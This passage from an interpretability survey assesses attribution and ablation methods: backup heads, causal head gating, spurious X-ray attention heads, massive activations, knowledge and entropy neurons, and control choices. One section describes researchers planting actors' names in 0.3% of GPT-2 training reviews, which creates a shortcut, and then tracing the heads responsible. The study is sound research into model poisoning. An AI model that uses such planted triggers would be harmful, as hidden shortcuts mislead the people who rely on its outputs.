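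Compensation can also happen without any component taking over the removed component's role. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4, and the neuron seems to compensate. In this case, the head's direct contribution is 4, but its true net effect on the answer is 2.

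Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent compensation works like this, and call such components *counterweights*. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons by different doses and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict. If a component were a dormant backup, it should do little until the signal is weak enough to switch it on. A counterweight's contribution should instead change in proportion to the dose:

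$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the dose, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron's contribution to the correct verdict in Qwen2.5 7B rose from −5.7 to 8.7 as the intervention grew stronger. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of two others fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. Because those two doses lay between the fitted ones, the result mainly shows that the response is gradual. Apart from a smaller test on GPT-2's name-moving heads, the study covers only this task, which has a one-word answer.

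Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response. Their backup heads were already contributing 0.57 to the margin before the ablation, and contributed more with each name-mover removed. The two accounts may therefore differ more over whether to call this behaviour "backup" than over what the heads do.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M when it removed ten retrieval heads one after another. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the word the model is about to repeat almost stopped doing so. The study then kept the retrieval heads but blocked their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads' contributions barely changed, so the response to a full ablation seems to depend partly on signals that travel through other components.

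### Finding heads that look irrelevant

A backup head that does nothing in the normal model is a problem for any ranking based on single ablations. Removing it has no effect, just as removing an irrelevant head has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on a component's normal activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can't always tell the two apart. Their alternative is to remove a known set of heads $S$ first, and then measure how much the effect of removing each other head $u$ has grown:

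$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ once } S \text{ is gone} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

Ranking heads by growth identified the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation. The result depended on removing the right three heads first. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths gave an average AUROC of 0.40, which is below chance.

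The 0.94 is probably a favourable case, because researchers identified the backups by how they responded to the loss of the name-movers. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, growth had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of how much each head compensated. In eight other models, heads selected by growth improved an incomplete account of the model's behaviour more than random heads did. But they outperformed the model's next-best induction heads, a stronger control, in only five.

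The method also requires a researcher to know in advance which heads to remove. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adjusting all heads at once. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact) before the output matrix. It then fits the gates so that the model still performs a task while as many gates as possible close. A head whose gate stays open is part of a set sufficient for the task.

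Ten runs with different random seeds produced very different sets of heads. The table gives the percentage of heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose gate value is at least 0.5.

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Maths | 25.3% | 75.0% |

The gap between the columns depends partly on the number of runs, since more runs can only lower the first figure and raise the second. Even so, many different sets of heads seem to be enough for the grammar task, so removing one head will often leave another sufficient set intact. If ablating a single head has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the head plays no part in the behaviour. It is also weak evidence of redundancy, because removing an irrelevant head would give the same result.

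### Text in the corner of an X-ray

This ambiguity affects the conclusions of *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, October 2026), a preprint on medical images. Hospitals often stamp text on X-rays, and a model can learn to associate the text with a diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for heads that attend to such text in a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs. The model collects information from an image's 196 patches in a summary token.

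In the first chest X-ray Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined, head 10 in layer 8 gave 34.6% of the summary token's attention to a single patch, which contained text in the image's top-left corner. An even spread would give each patch 0.5%, and the highest figure for any other head was 12.4%. They then classed an image as "spurious" if the head gave patches in the top-left corner more than twice as much attention, on average, as patches in the centre. Of 200 images, 123 (62%) met this criterion.

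The preprint later combines two separate results when it describes the head as placing 34.6% of its attention on text in 62% of images. In the 123 images, attention to the corner averaged 0.0164 per patch, or about 15% across all nine corner patches. The preprint also emphasises that the two groups of images do not overlap in their ratio of corner to lung attention, but they can't overlap, because that ratio defines the groups.

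To test whether the text attracted the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with a grey square of average brightness. Attention to the lungs rose from 0.0026 to 0.0202 per patch, as expected if the text had attracted the head, but attention to the corner rose too. The grey square stood out from the rest of the image and attracted the head, so the edit had replaced one cue with another.

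They then used *inpainting*, which fills the corner with texture continued from the surrounding image. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. On average, attention to the lungs rose to 1.52 times its original level in the spurious images and barely changed in the others (0.99 times). This is a much better test than the grey square, and it supports the claim that something in the corner attracts the head's attention.

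Inpainting removes the text and the contrast in the corner together, so it does not establish that the head responds to text as such. Contrast within the corner predicted the head's behaviour, and the head attended to the grey square, which contained no text. Replacing the letters with meaningless marks of similar contrast would separate the effect of text from that of contrast. Inpainting an equally large area elsewhere would also be a useful control, because the spurious images were selected for unusually high corner attention, and almost any disturbance might bring that attention closer to normal.

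Finally, Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed the head from a classifier that another developer had trained to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed the predicted diagnosis for 4.9% of the spurious images and 5.2% of the others, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.340). They found no significant difference in a second classifier either. Removing two more heads along with the first changed the diagnosis for 9.8% of the spurious images and 11.7% of the others (p = 0.532). They conclude that the model stores information about the text in many components, so removing a few leaves the shortcut intact.

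The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the classifiers do not use the text. Removing the two extra heads is a weak test of redundancy, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose those heads for their focused attention and report no evidence that they attend to the corner. Removing the first head changed only ten diagnoses, so the estimated difference between the groups is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 6 percentage points. They found that the first head kept attending to the corner when they retrained the original model on 200 X-rays, but they do not report whether it did so in the two classifiers they ablated.

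Inpainting the text could help settle whether the classifier uses it, if researchers measured the diagnosis as well as the attention. If the diagnoses changed when the text was removed, the classifier would be using the text, and the failed ablations would suggest that other components are involved. If the diagnoses stayed the same, the output would show no shortcut, and redundancy would not be needed to explain why the ablations failed.

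### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, first measured how inserting actors' names changed a model's output. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after planting one actor's name in a few positive reviews and another's in a few negative ones. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but the model learned to rely on them. It correctly labelled 84% of positive test reviews with their original names, but only 54% with the "negative" actor's name inserted. Inserting the "positive" actor's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

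They next looked for the heads responsible. For each review containing the "negative" actor, they made a copy that replaced the actor's name with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens. Matching the length kept every other word in the same position. They then copied one head's output at a time from the edited review into the original, letting the change affect the final output but not the components in between. This method, called *path patching*, measures a head's direct effect. Head 2 in the last layer had the largest direct effect, followed by two heads in the layer before. The head in the last layer also attended more to the planted name than to random names, and wrote more strongly towards one of the labels.

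Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether these heads were enough to produce the shortcut. They gave the model a review with a random name, but replaced the activations of the heads, and of the early MLP that feeds them, with those from the version with the "negative" actor. This reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. The identified components therefore account for much of the shortcut's effect, but a substantial part must depend on other parts of the model.

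A misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, but by only 6 after the heads were removed. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point, so the effect of removing the heads was fairly specific to the shortcut. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that later heads can compensate for an ablation. This is less of a concern for the head in the last layer, because no heads come after it.

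Like the director's name in the earlier example, the actor's name is a misleading cue that the model uses, so the attribution is right. The evidence is much stronger than in the X-ray study because changing the name changed the label, and the same heads passed both replacement and removal tests. But the attribution was also easier to test, because the researchers planted the cue themselves and knew which words to edit. The main patching results come from one GPT-2 model and 200 reviews.

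## Neurons scored by activation or gradient

The first token can distort rankings of neurons as well as heads. For neurons, it does so mostly by inflating the scores of those that fire strongly on it. A neuron can also rank highly because it responds to position or word frequency, or because it changes the model's confidence in every prediction. Researchers have argued since 2021 over whether "knowledge neurons", which supposedly store individual facts, score highly because of such effects.

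### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a number a *massive activation* if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at the same layer. In one example from Llama 2 7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. No more than four of about 40,000 numbers qualified, all at the first token or the first full stop or line break.

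Early MLPs write massive activations into the residual stream, and the neurons inside those MLPs can also have very large activations. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found such neurons at sink tokens in language models adapted for speech recognition. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) deleted what the first MLP in Llama 3 8B writes to the start token, and both the massive activations and the sinks disappeared. The meaning of the first token hardly matters, since *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first.

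A single position can dominate a neuron's mean activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 400 at the first token and 0.1 everywhere else. Its mean is 8.1 in a 50-token text and 2.1 in a 200-token text. A neuron that fires at 10 on place names, which make up one token in 20, has a mean of only 0.5. A search for place-name neurons that ranks by mean activation would put the first neuron far above the second. If the texts about places have 50 tokens and the control texts have 200, the first neuron also looks almost four times as active on places as on the controls.

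Leaving out the first position reduces the first neuron's mean to 0.1, but this is not enough in models that also have massive activations at other positions. Sun and colleagues found them only at the first token in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, but in Mistral 7B they also found them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace most attention layers with a kind that needs less computation, and found massive activations at the first word and first full stop of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." It is safer to leave out every position where the residual stream contains a massive activation.

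Ablation can mislead here too. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in one layer of Llama 2 7B to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, and perplexity became too large to compute. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. Like the constant part of a head's output, these activations carry little information about the text, but the model depends on them, so zeroing a neuron that helps produce them could harm performance on every task.

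### Knowledge neurons and integrated gradients

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT. The model had to fill in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored neurons only at the blank, so activations at the first token did not enter the scores directly. The score is an integrated gradient:

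$$\text{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's actual activation, and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the activation in brackets. Dai and colleagues raised the activation from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and averaged the gradients across those steps.

Only one neuron changes along this path, so the integral equals $P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$, the amount by which the answer's probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. The score therefore estimates the effect of ablating that neuron. A neuron with zero activation scores zero, and a neuron can score highly for any influence on the answer's probability, even one unrelated to the fact.

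For each fact, Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded prompts. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only the neurons selected for most of the prompts, intending to remove those that respond to the wording. For comparison, they repeated the procedure using each neuron's activation as its score.

| | Integrated gradients | Activation |
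|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability after zeroing | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the answer's probability after doubling | +31.2% | −1.3% |

Almost half of the neurons that ranked highest by activation for one fact also ranked highest for an unrelated one. Their average activation was 2.47 on texts that contained the fact and 2.24 on random texts, so most of them were neurons that are active on any text. Ranking by integrated gradients instead avoided this problem in BERT. The highly active neurons are also a useful control, because zeroing them barely changed the answer.

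Dai and colleagues also tested the knowledge neurons on text from web pages. They masked the answer in texts that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and a random word in texts that mentioned the subject without necessarily mentioning the answer. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on the first kind of text and 0.019 on the second. But a neuron that fires whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin" would produce the same difference, even if it had no connection with capitals.

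Some of their examples count against this explanation. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an activation of 6.36 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination. But these are the extremes for one fact. Sentences that lead to "Dublin" for other reasons, such as a writer's birthplace, would test more systematically whether the neurons respond to the word or the fact.

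### The same method finds neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to a rule of grammar. BERT had to match a noun with a singular determiner ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). One neuron met the criteria for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another met them for every pairing with "these" or "those". Neither neuron met them for determiners of the opposite number. Both were in the upper layers, where the method also finds most knowledge neurons.

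Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but usually comes before a plural noun. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and that "knowledge" is the wrong name for what they contain.

If the method also finds a couple of neurons for a choice between "this" and "these", then finding four neurons for a fact is not evidence that the model has a special store of facts. A model could still have both grammar neurons and knowledge neurons.

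Niu and colleagues also object that the neurons have too little control over the output. Suppressing the number neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. This is compatible with the original result, because an answer whose probability falls by 29%, say from 0.60 to 0.43, can still be the most likely one. But it limits how much the neurons can explain, since the rest of the model evidently supports the same answer.

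### A recurring group in GPT-2

In the single-author preprint *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the attribution for the last layer of GPT-2 small, using 20 factual prompts. He had already described a group of 27 neurons in this layer that he believes regulate when and how the layer changes a prediction. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons belonged to this group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance.

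Eight of the 27 neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, and they account for nearly all of the overlap. If these neurons stored individual facts, different ones should have appeared for "Paris" and "Jupiter".

The chance figure of 0.18 assumes that all 3,072 neurons in the layer are equally likely to score highly, but Balogh chose seven of the 27 partly because they fire on more than 75% of tokens. A neuron has to be active to get an attribution score, so frequent firing alone would make these seven appear more often than average. Balogh reports the overlap as a 36.5-fold enrichment, although the preprint's own figures give just over 40, and accepts that a comparison with equally influential neurons would lower it. The recurrence of the same neurons across unrelated facts is better evidence, as Balogh points out.

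He then zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt, which raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, by 0.3 to 24.3 points, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Balogh argues that these neurons favour common words such as "the", so removing them lets information from the attention layers through.

This result is puzzling if the top 20 neurons all had positive scores, because a positive score means that zeroing the neuron by itself lowers the answer's probability. Either the neurons interact strongly, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, which oppose the answer. Balogh does not report single-neuron effects that would distinguish these possibilities, or compare the top 20 with 20 other equally active neurons.

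Defenders of knowledge neurons can reply that Balogh tested GPT-2, which sees only the words before a blank, whereas BERT sees the words on both sides. Balogh leaves open whether his conclusion applies to BERT, where facts of different kinds shared only 0.09 neurons on average, with no sign of a recurring group. He also tested only the last layer of GPT-2, although Geva and colleagues, whom he cites, found that MLPs in the middle layers of such models promote correct facts.

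Keeping only the neurons common to several wordings of a fact does not remove neurons that rank highly for almost every prompt, because they also rank highly for every wording of that fact. Comparing unrelated facts reveals such neurons. Another possible reply, that Balogh took the top 20 for single prompts and does not mention the filtering step, is therefore weaker than it looks.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

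At least some of Balogh's 27 neurons have a known general effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied six *entropy neurons* in the last layer of GPT-2 small. These neurons change how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Four of the six (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among Balogh's 27, and 2910 is also one of the eight that recur in nearly every prompt.

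Entropy neurons write mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Their output changes the length of the residual stream vector, and therefore the number the final normalisation divides by, which scales all the logits together. If the correct answer has a logit of 3 and the only two alternatives each have a logit of 1, the correct answer's probability is 0.79. A neuron that halves all three logits lowers that probability to 0.58 without changing which answer ranks first.

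The neuron in this example would get an attribution score of −0.21 for "Paris" or any other answer with the same logits. A neuron with the opposite effect would get a positive score on every fact the model already gets right. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons of both kinds.

Entropy neurons might explain part of the 8-point rise, since zeroing a neuron that lowers confidence raises the probability of the leading answer. A researcher could test this by checking whether ablation changes the ranking of "Paris", "Berlin" and "Rome". If only the probabilities change, the neurons probably affect confidence rather than the choice of fact.

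### When the covariate is the neuron's function

Stolfo and colleagues also describe *token-frequency neurons*, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. If a neuron adds $c \ln p_t$ to the logit of a token with frequency $p_t$, the difference between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by

$$c \ln \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

For example, if $c$ is −0.2 and "Paris" is ten times as common as "Vilnius", the neuron shifts the difference by 0.46 in favour of "Vilnius". A researcher who compares facts with rare answers against facts with common ones could mistake the neuron for one that stores the rare facts. Using answers of similar frequency would prevent this.

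But the neuron also acts on frequency. When Stolfo and colleagues ablated such neurons in Pythia-410M while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction, the ablation affected the model's loss much less than without this constraint. Frequency therefore mediates the neuron's effect. Adjusting for it makes sense when testing whether the neuron stores facts about Vilnius, but would remove the effect of interest when testing whether the neuron regulates confidence.

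One of these neurons, in the last layer, suppresses common words and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall frequency of words because, as Stolfo and colleagues explain, the model on average predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants. Knowing whether a neuron promotes or suppresses common words is not enough to tell whether it makes the model more or less confident.

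A token's position can also confound these scores. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the first three layers of GPT-2 models whose activation depends on a token's position in the text. If every prompt has a name at position 10, such a neuron can look like a name detector. Adding a varying number of words before the name would expose the error. But in a study of how the model tracks position, removing the response to position from the score would hide the neurons the study is trying to find.

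Some neurons act through the attention sink. One neuron in a GPT-2 medium model increases a later head's attention to the first token, which shrinks the head's output. Adjusting for the head's sink share would probably remove most of this neuron's effect.

### Choosing control neurons

Most neurons do little on any given prompt, so a random set is often too weak a baseline. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the output weights of about four knowledge neurons, BERT gave the intended new answer in 34.4% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never worked. This shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not that the chosen neurons are specific to the particular fact.

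Control neurons should be in the same layer as the neuron being studied, fire about as often and as strongly, and have output vectors of similar length. Studies often match fewer properties. Gurnee and colleagues compared an entropy neuron with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, but excluded those with the largest weights and those with the least varied effects on the logits, the two properties that had made the entropy neuron stand out. The comparison shows that the neuron is unusual, but not whether large weights alone would produce the same effect.

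*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) used many more controls. It removed entropy neurons and measured how often models switched between information in the prompt and facts learned in training. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, the effect was in the top 1% when compared with removing each of 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. Entropy neurons have unusually large weights, so the result would be more convincing if the random sets matched them on output size.

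Stolfo and colleagues matched their controls more closely in an experiment on heads. To test whether induction heads activate an entropy neuron when text repeats, they forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token. Their control heads came from the same two layers and also gave the first token more than 0.6 of their attention on average, but had low induction scores. Disabling one induction head this way clearly lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling all three brought it close to its level on text without repetition.

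Alternatively, the score can include each neuron's output weights. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes one such score, which measures how much each neuron contributes to the MLP's output. Gao and colleagues used it to find neurons that predict false answers. This avoids ranking active neurons highly when they contribute little, though a neuron that contributes a lot on every prompt would still rank highly.

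### Unrelated prompts and ordinary inputs

Comparing the highest-ranked neurons for unrelated tasks is an easy check, but an overlap does not prove that the shared neurons are irrelevant to either task. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues in which many "safety neurons" also turned up in a search for neurons linked to helpfulness. Their activation patterns differed between the two, so they may contribute to safety and helpfulness in different ways.

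A more direct test is whether changing a neuron affects one fact or entity and leaves others alone. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports such tests in Qwen2.5 7B on "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or other entity across many prompts. Multiplying such a cell's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity. The model still wrote fluently, and its recall of other entities stayed close to normal. This would be hard to explain if the neuron affected confidence in general.

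Activating an entity's neuron at a placeholder word could also restore access to facts about that entity, compared with activating a different entity's neuron. This control is well chosen because both neurons are selective for an entity, but only one is selective for the entity being tested. These recent results support localisation, with two limits. Reversing a neuron's activation is a stronger intervention than removing it, so the model may depend on the neuron less than the loss of recall suggests. Also, a neuron that helps the model find information about an entity need not store each fact itself.

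Researchers also often name a neuron after the texts that activate it most, but these texts may not be representative of everything that activates it. Gurnee and colleagues show a neuron that responds most strongly to places in Canada. Suppose a similar neuron has an activation of 10 on Canadian places, which make up one token in 1,000. Its activation is 3 on a tenth of all other tokens and 0 on the rest. Its top examples will all be Canadian places, but these places account for only 3% of its total activation.

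Gurnee and colleagues' own test uses all tokens instead of the top examples. They calculate how much of the variance in a neuron's activation a label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{without}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{with}}}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens with the label, $\sigma^2$ is the variance over all tokens, and the other two variances are for tokens with and without the label. In the invented example, "Canadian place" explains about 10% of the variance. The label correctly describes the neuron's strongest responses but would be a poor guide to what else changes when someone removes the neuron.

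Explanations based on activation can also fail intervention tests. Huang and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, studied neuron explanations written by a language model. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and interventions based on them had little or no causal effect.
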